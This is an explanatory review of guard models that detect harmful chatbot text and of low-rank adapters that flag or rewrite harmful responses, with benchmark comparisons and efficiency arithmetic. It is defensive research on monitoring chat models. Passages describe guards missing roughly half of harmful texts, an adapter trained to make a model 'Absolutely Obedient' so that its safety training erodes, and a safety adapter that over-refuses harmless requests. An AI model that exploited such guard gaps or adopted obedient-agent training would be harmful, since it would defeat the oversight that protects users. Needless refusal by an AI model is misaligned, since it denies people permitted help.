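# Low-rank adapters for detecting several kinds of harm and rewriting harmful responses

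## What are guard models, low-rank adapters and response rewriting?

A guard model is a machine-learning model that detects whether the text going into or coming out of a chatbot is harmful, and often what kind of harm it involves. It supplements the chatbot's own safety training. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes guard models as external monitors that block or flag content without necessarily altering the underlying language model. A low-rank adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers add to an existing language model and train for a new task, such as detecting harm, while the model's original weights stay frozen. Once an answer has been judged harmful, a response rewriter uses the prompt and the answer to write a safer one, whereas a simpler system would discard the answer.

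Guard models, low-rank adapters and response rewriting are each useful alone. Combining them is attractive because adapters are small, so one language model can hold several, some for detecting harm and some for rewriting responses, in a fraction of the memory that the same number of separate models would need.

### One exchange from start to finish

Harkar, in *What is Granite Guardian?*, an explainer from IBM, gives a simple case. A user asks a travel planner built on a language model for an itinerary. IBM's guard model, Granite Guardian, first screens the request for sensitive information and harmful content. The planner then writes its recommendations, and the guard examines those too, this time for privacy leaks, inaccuracy, bias and relevance. Each check yields a risk score. Harkar treats a score of 0 to 0.3 as safe, 0.4 to 0.7 as material for review before approval, and 0.8 to 1.0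 as material to flag or restrict. (Scores between the bands have no assigned treatment, so the scheme is an illustration more than a specification.)

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write the response check as a formula. They work for Enkrypt AI, a company that sells such systems, but the formula is neutral. Let y be the model's response, s(y) the guard's risk score and τ the threshold:

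- if s(y) ≤ τ, the user receives y;
- if s(y) > τ, the user receives nothing.

Rewriting changes only the second line, so that the user receives R(x, y), where x is the prompt and R is the rewriter. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*. If a router detects harm in the response, it selects one of six harm types, and an adapter trained for that type writes the correction. Otherwise, the user receives the original response.

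Chatbots usually display their answers word by word as they produce them, but most guards need the complete answer, so a harmful passage can reach the screen before the check begins. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard variant that scores each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears, so the system can stop mid-response. This suits blocking better than rewriting, because a rewriter that works from the whole response makes the user wait while the system holds back the text until it is complete.

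### What a guard model reads and returns

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and most later guards have followed its pattern. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023, *Llama Guard*) further trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on conversations that Meta's red team (staff who probe a system for failures) had labelled. The guard's input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what is and is not acceptable in each; an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's; the conversation; and the required answer format.

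The first line of the model's answer is "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories. Before writing the first line, the model assigns a probability to the word "unsafe". This probability serves as the risk score, which an operator can compare with any threshold.

Because the list of categories is part of the input, an operator can change it without retraining the model. Inan and colleagues prepared the model for this by altering the training examples in two ways. In some examples, they removed a random selection of the categories that the text did not violate. In others, they removed every category that it did violate and changed the correct answer to "safe". The same text can therefore be unsafe under one list and safe under another, so the model has to use the list to classify it correctly.

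Later guards differ in what they return. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) briefly describes WildGuard as giving three judgements: whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Granite Guardian, which IBM distributes both as full models and as LoRA adapters, outputs "yes" or "no" for one criterion at a time. The software documentation *GraniteGuardian* describes an optional mode that adds written reasoning but takes longer. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) reads scores from a classification head, a small output layer on the chat model, instead of generating text.

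Qwen3Guard adds a middle verdict, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context. To find such text, its developers trained one model on data rich in safe examples and another on data rich in unsafe ones, had both label data that neither had trained on, and marked the disagreements as controversial. An operator can then count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On F1, an accuracy score out of 100 explained below, the 8-billion-parameter version gets 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on a benchmark called Aegis, but 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. The two benchmarks have different thresholds for harm, and neither mode suits both. The developers' headline average of 90.0 on English prompts uses the better mode for each benchmark, which overstates the model's performance in practice because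 an operator does not know in advance which mode will work better on their traffic.

A guard may not need to be large. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) report that their model with 0.3 billion parameters averages 87.7 on harmful prompts, against 89.4 for the best of the 7-to-27-billion-parameter guards they compared, with up to 16 times the throughput. Campbell and colleagues argue that small classifiers lack the judgement to handle disguised requests. If they are right, it makes sense to add an adapter to a large model and use that model's abilities. If small models can handle disguised requests too, the case for adapters depends more on rewriting than on detection.

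### Judging a prompt and judging a response

In an example from Llama Guard, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning. Inan and colleagues separate classifying user prompts from classifying assistant responses because users mostly ask for things and assistants mostly supply them. The model card for IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B* also treats the two tasks as fundamentally different uses.

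The opposite case, a harmful request followed by a polite refusal, is more common in practice. A guard that relies only on the topic would flag both the request and the refusal. Zaratiana and colleagues therefore detect refusals separately and label a response safe if they detect one, regardless of any other result. Some rules apply only to prompts or only to responses. For example, Qwen3Guard applies its category for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safety training, only to prompts. A response can also be at fault for what it leaves out. Under Llama Guard's guidelines, a supportive reply to a user who hints at self-harm is still a violation if it doesn't point to health resources, so labeling the reply correctly requires reading the prompt.

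In the *Qwen3Guard* comparison, all seven guards from other developers averaged lower on English responses than on English prompts. WildGuard averaged 85.8 on prompts and 79.9 on responses, and PolyGuard averaged 87.0 and 74.0. Because the two averages come from largely different test sets, they establish only that some collections of responses are hard. On Aegis 2.0, which has both prompts and responses, WildGuard did slightly better on the responses (83.2 against 80.7), and Llama Guard scored about equally on the prompts and responses in its own test set. The response score is the relevant one for rewriting, since a rewriter runs only on responses that the guard has flagged.

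### Low-rank adaptation, step by step

A language model handles text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and most of its weights sit in large matrices that multiply those vectors. Take one such matrix, W, with d rows and k columns. Given an input vector x, it produces Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W, and the result is a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze W and trained a correction beside it:

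h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Here A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and r, the rank, is far smaller than d or k. The expression BAx is easiest to follow from right to left. A reduces x to r numbers. B spreads those r numbers over d outputs, and the network adds them to what W produced. However long the training lasts, the correction can respond to only r directions in the input, which is what "low rank" means. (Elesedy and colleagues and Campbell and colleagues write AB where Hu and colleagues write BA. The letters change places and the method is the same.)

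The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and dividing by r means that developers can change the rank without searching for a new learning rate each time. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and left it there. Elesedy and colleagues used a rank of 32 and an α of 64, so their correction is multiplied by 2.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model until the first training step. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient of each contains the other as a factor.

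For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 32, A and B have 131,072 weights each, or 262,144 in total, which is 1.6% of the original. The total grows in proportion to the rank, so a rank of 8 needs 0.4%, and at a rank of 2,048 the adapter would be as large as the matrix.

A model contains hundreds of such matrices, and the developer chooses which of them get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention layers, where the model relates each word to the others using four matrices called query, key, value and output. On GPT-3, rank-4 adapters on query and value, with about 18 million trainable weights in total, reached 73.7% on WikiSQL, a test of turning questions into database queries. Adapters with the same number of weights on query and key reached 71.4%. Later work often adapts more of the model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*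 (2026) includes a safety adapter of rank 16 on every linear layer in layers 0 through 20.

The method assumes that a pretrained model needs only a small, simple change to learn a new task. Hu and colleagues found surprisingly strong support for this. On WikiSQL, query and value adapters scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64, a difference well within the run-to-run variation of half a point. They did not expect such small ranks to work for every task. For a task in a language the base model had not been trained on, for example, retraining the whole model might well work better. They tested tasks such as database queries, sentence comparison and summarization, but not harm detection, so the right rank for a safety adapter still needs to be measured.

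After training, a developer can merge the adapter into the model or keep it separate. Merging means computing W + (α/r)BA once and storing the sum in place of W, so the model runs with no extra delay. Subtracting the same product restores the original. Keeping A and B separate adds a little arithmetic at each adapted matrix, but the developer can switch them on when needed and the base model is always available. Separate adapters suit a chatbot that has to answer, then judge its answer, then perhaps rewrite it. They also suit a server with many users, since a merged matrix applies one task to everybody in the batch. Adapters save storage whether or not they are merged for use. Hu and colleagues put GPT-3 at 350 gigabytes and one adapter for it at 35 megabytes, so a hundred specialised versions take about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would take 35,000.

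### How to measure a guard

Suppose a guard examines 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful, and produces these invented results.

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged responses that really are harmful: 80 of 125, or 0.64. Recall is the share of harmful responses that the guard flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80. The remaining 20 are what Kuamr and colleagues call residual risk. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that the guard flags: 45 of 900, or 0.05. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either of them is low. Here it is 0.71. (Many papers multiply these figures by 100.)

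More than a third of this guard's flags are mistakes, even though its false-positive rate is only 5%, because there are nine times as many harmless responses as harmful ones. The same arithmetic applies to real guards. Elesedy and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 on a collection called BeaverTails-30k and found a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.52 and a false-positive rate of 0.03. Those figures imply that roughly half the test set is harmful. If only one response in ten were harmful, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 0.66, and with one in a hundred it would be 0.15. When a guard wrongly flags a harmless response, a blocking system withholds the answer, while a rewriting system still gives the user one, though it may be worse than the original.

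Papers average F1 differently. The 0.71 above is the F1 for the harmful class, and the F1 for the harmless class is 0.96. The plain average of the two, called macro-averaged F1, is 0.84. The average weighted by the number of examples in each class is 0.94. Zaratiana and colleagues report macro-averaged F1 and Kuamr and colleagues report the weighted average, so the same predictions could score ten points higher under the second paper's measure.

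All of these measures depend on the threshold. In the example, raising the threshold so that the guard flags only 60 harmful responses and 10 harmless ones increases precision to 0.86 and lowers recall to 0.60, while F1 hardly changes. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) does not depend on a single threshold. It is calculated by plotting precision against recall at every possible threshold and measuring the area under the curve. A guard that ranks every harmful text above every harmless one scores 1, and a guard that ranks at random scores about the share of harmful texts in the set, here 0.1. Inan and colleagues chose AUPRC partly because it helps an operator pick a threshold to suit the application. AUPRC requires a score, so they could not compute it for GPT-4 or Microsoft's Azure service, which did not supply probabilities.

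A guard model can have a high AUPRC and still make poor decisions, because AUPRC reflects how well it could separate harmful texts from harmless ones with a well-chosen threshold, while F1 depends on the threshold actually used. In the test by Elesedy and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 had an AUPRC of 0.89 but missed nearly half of the harmful texts at a threshold of 0.5, which was too high for the scores it gave them. Similarly, in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard has the best average AUPRC of the guards compared, but the newer LLaDA-Guard has a higher F1 for prompts on two of the benchmarks.

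### Where the ideas came from

Hu and colleagues published LoRA in June 2021 as a general way to adapt large models with less computation, not specifically for safety. Social media and comment pages were already using automatic moderation services such as the Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. Inan and colleagues introduced Llama Guard in 2023 to address what they saw as three shortcomings of these services for chatbots: they did not distinguish the user from the assistant, each enforced a fixed policy, and they ran on small models.

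Rewriting comes from a separate line of research. Researchers in text detoxification trained models to make abusive text civil while keeping its meaning, typically working on single sentences such as online comments. Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, applied revision to whole chatbot responses. A model wrote an answer, criticised it using a written principle, and revised it. The revised answers then served as training data, so the revision took place before release and didn't delay responses to users.

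By 2024 researchers had moved the correction into the live conversation. Campbell and colleagues trace their system to two papers from that year. Ji and colleagues trained a separate model to correct any chatbot's answers, and Ngweta and colleagues added a small classifier to choose among several correctors. An operator had to run each corrector alongside the chatbot, and each had to reread the conversation from the beginning before it could start writing. Campbell and colleagues replaced these separate models with adapters on the model that had written the answer.

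## How can one base model take on several safety tasks?

A chat model can serve as its own guard or corrector only if it still chats normally after training for that task. Developers have found several ways to preserve normal chat, which differ mainly in which weights the tasks share and whether training for one task can worsen performance on another.

### Turning an adapter on and off

The simplest arrangement is LoRA-Guard, which Elesedy and colleagues at Samsung presented in 2024. Its adapter is off while the model chats and on while it checks for harm. The team wanted a guard that could run on a phone, since phones rarely have enough memory for a second large language model.

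They divide a chat model into an embedding φ, which turns tokens into vectors, a transformer f, which turns those vectors into features, and an output head, which turns the features into a score for every possible next token. When the model chats on input x, it computes

next-token scores = h_chat(f(φ(x)))

When it guards, it computes

harm scores = h_guard(f′(φ(x)))

Here f′ is the same transformer with the adapter switched on, and h_guard is a new classification head. In Elesedy and colleagues' later version, this head has one output for safe or unsafe and one for each of 14 harm categories. The two paths share the embedding and the transformer's original weights. Training changes only the adapter and the new head.

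Because the developers never merge the adapter into the model, switching it off recovers the chat model exactly, with each layer computing Wx as before. They don't need to run a benchmark to check that the chatbot is still as good. An earlier method, Self-Guard, fine-tuned the chat model to review its own answers and tag the harmful ones. That also saves memory, but it changes the weights used for chat, so the model may lose some of its other abilities.

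The memory saving is easy to check for Llama-3.1-8B. The model has 32 layers. In each, the query matrix maps 4,096 numbers to 4,096 and the key matrix maps 4,096 numbers to 1,024. Elesedy and colleagues put rank-32 adapters on these two matrices only, which gives

32 layers × 32 × [(4,096 + 4,096) + (4,096 + 1,024)] = 13,631,488 weights

The classification head adds about 61,000 more weights. The paper rounds the total to 10⁷, which is about a quarter too low, but the actual total is still only 0.17% of the chat model. At two bytes per weight, the guard needs about 27 megabytes, while a separate guard with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes. This memory saving applies only to someone who already runs the chat model and has access to its weights. LoRA-Guard can't work with a chatbot that is available only through a company's interface.

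Sharing weights does not mean sharing computation. While the model writes its answer, it stores attention keys and values for every token in its KV cache, and it computes all of them with the adapter off. Switching the adapter on changes the queries and keys in the first layer. That changes how much weight the layer gives to each token, and so changes its output, which is the input to the second layer, and so on up the model. The stored numbers no longer match what f′ would compute, so the model has to read the whole conversation again. (Activated LoRA, a later variant, avoids most of this rereading.)

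Elesedy and colleagues trained their adapters on BeaverTails-30k and compared them with Llama Guard 3 on three test sets. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter versions. The LoRA-Guard figures are medians of three training runs.

| Test set | Guard | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails-30k | LoRA-Guard | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
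| OpenAI moderation | LoRA-Guard | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| ToxicChat | LoRA-Guard | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

On BeaverTails-30k, LoRA-Guard separates harmful from harmless text better than Llama Guard 3 and catches far more of the harmful text. It also flags 15% of the harmless examples, against 3% for Llama Guard 3. This comparison favors LoRA-Guard, which had trained on other examples from the same collection. A fairer comparison is with a version of Llama Guard 2 whose 8 billion weights Meta retrained on BeaverTails-30k. That model has an F1 of 0.85 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, while LoRA-Guard has 0.88 and 0.15. The train and test splits differ, so I would not read much into the 0.03 difference in F1, but the small adapter performs at least about as well.

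The advantage disappears on unfamiliar text. On OpenAI's moderation set, LoRA-Guard flags 51% of harmless prompts, compared with 17% for Llama Guard 3, probably because the BeaverTails labels use a low threshold for harm. On ToxicChat, which contains real conversations with the chatbot Vicuna, both guards do badly, and OpenAI's moderation service does much better, with an AUPRC of 0.63. Elesedy and colleagues checked whether the poor results came from the many ToxicChat examples that pair a harmful prompt with a refusal, but scoring the prompts alone helped only a little. Removing the jailbreak attempts didn't help at all.

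The training data seem to matter more than the design. In their 2024 experiments, Elesedy and colleagues trained LoRA-Guard on ToxicChat, and the version built on Llama-3-8B reached an AUPRC of 0.90 on the same dataset. A developer who uses this design therefore needs training examples that resemble the expected traffic. The harm categories are also fixed at training time, so adding one requires retraining, unlike with Llama Guard.

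### Side networks that read the base model's activations

Later work kept the frozen base model and tried to avoid the second pass. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, put the safety weights beside the base model instead of inside its layers. Each layer of the base model produces activations, the vectors it passes to the next layer. A small side network computes a harm score from these activations. It sends nothing back, so the base model's computation is unchanged and the guard can reuse it.

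The Apple team tried three kinds of side network on Qwen2.5 7B. The simplest is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of activations into a probability. A larger one is a stack of narrow layers that takes in activations from every layer of the base model. The largest is a "ladder" network, a shrunken copy of the base model with 25 million weights and a connection from each layer of the original. For comparison, the team also trained the shrunken copy as a separate guard without those connections, and a LoRA adapter on the full model, which requires running the full model a second time.

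Krishna and colleagues instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the guard scores a randomly chosen harmful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. ToxiGen tests for subtle hate speech, Aegis 2.0 for harmful prompts, BeaverTails for harmful responses and SummEdits for factual errors in summaries.

| Guard | Extra computation | ToxiGen | Aegis 2.0 | BeaverTails | SummEdits |
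|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate small model | under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | under 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Narrow layers | under 1% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Ladder network | under 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LoRA on the full model | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The separate small model and the ladder network are about the same size, so the gap in their performance shows how much the activations help. The gap is modest for harmful prompts and responses and very large for summaries. Spotting a factual error requires comparing a summary with its source, which a network of 25 million weights can barely do alone. The ladder network receives activations from the 7-billion-parameter model, which has already done much of that comparison.

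Oddly, the full LoRA guard does no better than logistic regression on Aegis 2.0. Krishna and colleagues suspect they may not have found the best training settings for it, and they don't claim that side networks are superior. Even so, a guard that adds under 1% overhead and performs nearly as well as one that adds 100% is a serious alternative to LoRA for detection.

Writing is harder for a side network. Krishna and colleagues also trained side modules to make a chatbot's answers safer as it writes them, using Zephyr-7B, a chat model without explicit safety training. The module produces its own next-token scores, and the system mixes them with the base model's:

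mixed scores = w × base scores + (1 − w) × side scores

The operator can change w at any time without retraining. The StrongREJECT benchmark measures how much convincing help a model gives with forbidden requests, and the MT-Bench benchmark measures the general quality of its conversation. Ordinary LoRA safety training cut the StrongREJECT score by 93% and kept 90% of the MT-Bench score. An improved ladder module, at its best setting of w = 0.4, cut the StrongREJECT score by only 45% and kept 91% of the MT-Bench score.

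The results improved when a second side network, trained to detect harmful prompts, controlled the mixture. The system used the base model alone for prompts that this network classified as safe and the side module alone for the rest. This cut the StrongREJECT score by 93%, kept 98% of the MT-Bench score and needed less than 2% extra computation. Some of the safety gain may just come from poorly written answers, because StrongREJECT gives low scores to any unhelpful answer and the same module's MT-Bench score had dropped quickly when w fell below 0.4.

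A larger module, which duplicates the base model's last two layers and trains the duplicates with LoRA, generated better text and added about 6% more computation. On its own, it reduced the StrongREJECT score by 86% and kept 92% of the MT-Bench score. When the detector controlled it, it reduced StrongREJECT by 83% with no discernible loss on MT-Bench, and the added computation was less than 8%. A response rewriter has to produce whole answers, so it would probably need a module closer to this one than to a logistic regression.

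Side modules can't interfere with one another through the base model, because none of them changes its activations. But one module's error can still prevent another from working. If the detector misses a harmful prompt, the safer writer never starts. Krishna and colleagues combined at most two modules, so we don't know how well a larger collection would work.

### Several adapters active at once

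*LS-Guard* (Liang and Liao, 2026) runs two adapters together in a separate guard model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A central adapter holds safety knowledge that applies to every chat model, and each chat model the guard protects has its own specialist adapter. Liang and Liao argue that a guard should account for which model it is protecting because chat models fail in different ways. For example, one model might refuse a question about money laundering while another gives a usable plan.

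To train the specialists, Liang and Liao sent malicious prompts to six chat models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral 7B, and collected the responses. A jury of three other language models labelled each exchange. Human evaluators checked 100 labels and found 94.5% correct, although the evaluators agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement).

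Adapters that train together can learn the same thing several times, or can pull the model in conflicting directions. Liang and Liao discourage this by adding two penalties to the usual language-modelling loss:

L = L_lm + αL_orth + βL_stab

The second penalty, L_stab, grows as the central adapter moves away from its starting point, so no single chat model's data can drag it too far. The orthogonality penalty, L_orth, takes every pair of adapters i and j and adds up

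‖(B_iA_i)ᵀ(B_jA_j)‖²

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, so the expression is the sum of the squares of the matrix's entries. It is zero when every correction adapter i can make is perpendicular to every correction adapter j can make. A layer with 4,096 outputs has 4,096 independent directions, and a rank-16 adapter can push the output in at most 16 of them, so seven adapters need at most 112. But perpendicular corrections still change the same vector, which later layers process as a whole, so the penalty reduces interference but doesn't rule it out.

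At run time, the guard adds a weighted mixture of the two relevant adapters to the frozen layer:

h = Wx + γ × central correction + (1 − γ) × specialist correction

Performance peaked at a γ of about 0.7, so the best mixture gave more weight to the central adapter. Liang and Liao also retrained the guard without each kind of adapter in turn. For GPT-3.5, F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.86 without the central adapter and to 0.87 without the specialist. Removing the central adapter hurt performance more for five of the six chat models, all except Llama 3.

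These differences are small, and so is LS-Guard's lead over other guards. Compared with AegisGuard, a single guard for all chat models, its F1 is 0.02 higher on GPT-3.5, nearly 0.01 lower on Claude, and about 0.005 higher on average over the six models. The lead is wider on test sets from outside the training data. On BeaverTails, for example, LS-Guard scores 0.844 for Llama 3 and AegisGuard 0.803.

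Liang and Liao also retested the two earlier designs. The side-network method scored higher than LoRA-Guard on GPT-3.5's responses (0.860 against 0.830) but lower on Mistral's (0.862 against 0.877), where LoRA-Guard also slightly outscored LS-Guard. The scores for Claude, Qwen and Gemma are less reliable. On Claude's responses, a small fine-tuned BERT model scores 0.955, while WildGuard scores 0.249, compared with 0.840 on Mistral's. This gap suggests that the guards trained on this data learned some peculiarity of it.

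### Adding a safety adapter to a task adapter

Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task can weaken the safety training it already has, even if the developer intends no such thing. Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, try to repair the damage by training a safety adapter separately and adding it to the task adapter. If B₁A₁ is the task adapter and B₂A₂ the safety adapter, the combined weights are

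W + (1 − λ)B₁A₁ + λB₂A₂

With λ at 0 only the task adapter has an effect, and with λ at 1 only the safety adapter does. Between those values, both act on every token of every answer, so they have more room to interfere with each other than in the other designs. The training doesn't keep the two corrections separate, and one may cancel some of what the other adds.

The experiment used Llama-2-7B-chat and an intentionally bad task adapter, trained on 30 examples stating that the model was now an "Absolutely Obedient Agent". The safety adapter was trained on 10 to 30 harmful prompts paired with refusals, some blunt and some more conversational. GPT-4 then rated the combined model's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5.

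| Safety weight λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness rate | 44.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 32.9% | 2.0% |

Almost all of the improvement comes between 0.3 and 0.4. At 0.4 the model kept its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and did as well as before on a small summarisation test, but it refused too many harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. Gudipudi and colleagues recommend 0.3 as a balanced setting, which is hard to accept when a third of the answers to harmful requests still get the worst possible rating. They tested nothing between the two settings, so there may be a usable compromise there, or the model may switch abruptly from one behaviour to the other.

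The weights on the two adapters need to sum to 1. When Gudipudi and colleagues left the task adapter at full strength and added the safety adapter, MMLU scores fell as the safety weight rose. Leaving out the conversational refusals also lowered MMLU scores and made the model refuse more ordinary prompts.

The 44.2% starting point may be too high, because GPT-4 sometimes gave a harmful rating to an answer that opened with the obedient agent's set phrase and then refused. The test of needless refusals is also open to doubt, because its 50 prompts came from XSTest, which had also supplied training examples for both adapters. A simpler remedy, mixing 3% safety data into the task data, worked about as well, though its success depended on which safety prompts were used. The main advantage of fusion is that an operator can adjust λ later without retraining.

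Fusing two adapters by taking a weighted average of them makes sense when both behaviours should shape the same answer. It is a poor fit for a guard and a rewriter, because the guard has to return a verdict and the rewriter a new response, and there is no obvious reason to expect the averaged adapter to do either job well.

### A published library of adapters

IBM's *Granite Guardian Library* is closer to a software package. It contains four LoRA adapters for one small base model, granite-4.0-micro, and each does a separate job:

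- Guardian Core judges whether a prompt or response meets a stated criterion, such as violence, social bias or jailbreaking, and returns "yes" or "no".
- Factuality Detection checks a response against source passages, including passages that contradict one another.
- Factuality Correction rewrites a response that contains factual errors.
- Policy Guardrails compares a scenario with a written policy and returns a verdict of compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

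The adapters share the base model and nothing else. An application can run one to find a factual error and another to correct it.

IBM's companion software, *Granite Switch*, packages the base model and its adapters into a single set of files. Each adapter has a control token, a special marker that switches it on for the text that follows. The adapters use only the base model's stored keys and values, so one adapter's internal state can't affect another. Separate teams can therefore train adapters without coordinating, and a developer can replace one without retesting the internals of the rest. Mistakes can still pass between adapters through the text. For example, if the detector wrongly reports an error and the application passes that report on, the corrector may change a correct sentence.

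An adapter works only with the base model it was trained for, so every new generation of base model needs a new set of adapters. IBM Research first released the library for granite-4.0-micro, and according to IBM Research's *Building AI more like software*, it is now available for all Granite 4.1 models.

IBM Research reports that Granite 4.1 3B has a balanced accuracy of 51%, about the same as guessing, when prompted to check whether a response follows a set of instructions. With an adapter trained for that task, it reaches 84%. This example comes from a sister library and concerns instruction-following, so it is encouraging for narrow adapters in general but isn't evidence about detecting harm.

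### One adapter for each task, or one for all of them?

IBM's library uses separate adapters for verdicts and corrected responses because these two types of output need different training. A single adapter detects violence, profanity, bias and other harms, and the criterion in the prompt determines which one it checks for. IBM's guard models also accept criteria that the operator writes, such as "the message contains personal information", although IBM warns that custom criteria need testing.

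LoRA-Guard also uses a single adapter for all harms, but its classification head scores every category in one pass, while a guard that checks one criterion at a time needs a pass for each. However, retraining the shared adapter to add a category can shift the scores of all the others, and the operator may have to choose every threshold again. With a separate adapter for each harm, only the new one would need training and testing.

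The case for separate adapters is weaker on accuracy. Some harms have few training examples, and an adapter trained only on those can't learn from what the categories have in common. Liang and Liao found that removing the shared adapter usually hurt performance more than removing the specialist. This is the closest evidence, but it applies only loosely because their specialists correspond to chat models rather than harms.

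Giving each harm its own detector also creates a practical problem. LS-Guard can use the right specialist because the operator knows which chat model is running, but nobody knows in advance which harm a response contains, so a system with ten specialist detectors would have to run all ten. Campbell and colleagues' system avoids this by using one shared detector to identify the harm, which determines which specialist rewriter to use. IBM has published a simpler version for Granite Guardian 3.2, in which the guard model detects harm without an adapter and then loads a single LoRA adapter to correct the response, whatever the harm.

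## What does it cost to run several adapters in one conversation?

An adapter takes up little memory, but an ordinary one has to process the whole conversation before it can generate its first word. The system therefore processes the same text three times if the base model answers the user, one adapter checks the answer for harm, and another rewrites it. Researchers at IBM designed a variant called activated LoRA to avoid this repetition.

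### What the KV cache stores

In an attention layer, each token's vector x produces a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. Chat models use causal attention, so the layer compares the query only with the keys of that token and earlier ones. It converts the results into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. Later tokens can't change a token's key and value, so the model stores both in the KV cache. To write token 4,001, the model computes one new query, key and value in each layer. Without the cache, it would have to run the previous 4,000 tokens through every layer again.

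The model fills the cache for a prompt before it writes anything, in a step called prefill, so a long prompt delays the first word. Rajput (2026) timed this step on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*. Prefill took 88 milliseconds for 2,048 tokens and 413 milliseconds for 8,192, and the cache for the longer prompt occupied 940 megabytes.

Servers often keep a cache after a request ends, in case another request begins with the same text. The two texts must match from the first token, as *Mirage* (2026) notes, because a token's key and value depend on all the tokens before it.

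### Why an ordinary adapter has to reread everything

LoRA-Guard has to reprocess the conversation once its adapter is on, because the cached keys and values no longer match those the adapted model would compute. The same is true of other ordinary adapters. For example, an adapter on the key matrix replaces W_K with W_K + Δ_K, where Δ_K is the adapter's correction.

Suppose Llama-3.1-8B has just finished an answer, bringing the conversation to 4,000 tokens. A classifier and then a rewriter process the conversation, each prompted by a 4-token instruction. The model has 32 layers, and in each layer a token's key and value have 1,024 numbers each. At two bytes per number, the cache needs 32 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token.

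| | Ordinary LoRA | Activated LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the classifier reads before its verdict | 4,004 | 4 |
| Tokens the rewriter reads before its first word | 4,004 | 4 |
| Extra cache for both readings | 1,050 MB | 1 MB |

The rewriter then writes its response, say 300 tokens, and activated LoRA doesn't shorten that step. When the user replies, the base model also has to read those 300 tokens, because the rewriter computed their keys and values with its own weights. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) consider this extra reading minor in *Activated LoRA*, since adapters usually write little and models read much faster than they write. A rewriter writes more than most adapters, but 300 tokens is still far fewer than 4,000. For this reason, Campbell and colleagues use activated LoRA for both their router and their rewriters.

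### How activated LoRA works

An activated LoRA adapter has no effect until a trigger sequence appears in the text. If the adapter switches on at position t, the key for the token at position i is

- W_K x_i if i < t;
- (W_K + Δ_K) x_i if i ≥ t.

The same rule applies to queries and values. To run the adapter, the application adds the trigger to the end of the conversation. For most of their specialised adapters, Greenewald and colleagues used a trigger of three or four tokens that included a one-word description of the task, such as "certainty". The adapter could instead switch on at the first word of its output, but starting at the trigger gives it a few more tokens to gather information from the conversation, which often improved its performance.

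For the text before the trigger, the base model's cache is identical to what the model with an activated adapter would compute. In the first layer, those tokens have the same input vectors and weights as in the base model, so their queries, keys and values are the same. Causal attention prevents them from drawing on anything after the trigger, where the weights differ, so the layer's output for them is also the same. Each later layer therefore receives the same inputs, and the same reasoning applies. Tokens after the trigger use the adapted weights and attend to the stored keys and values. When the conversation doubles in length, the attention work before the first word of output roughly doubles for an activated adapter and roughly quadruples for an ordinary one.

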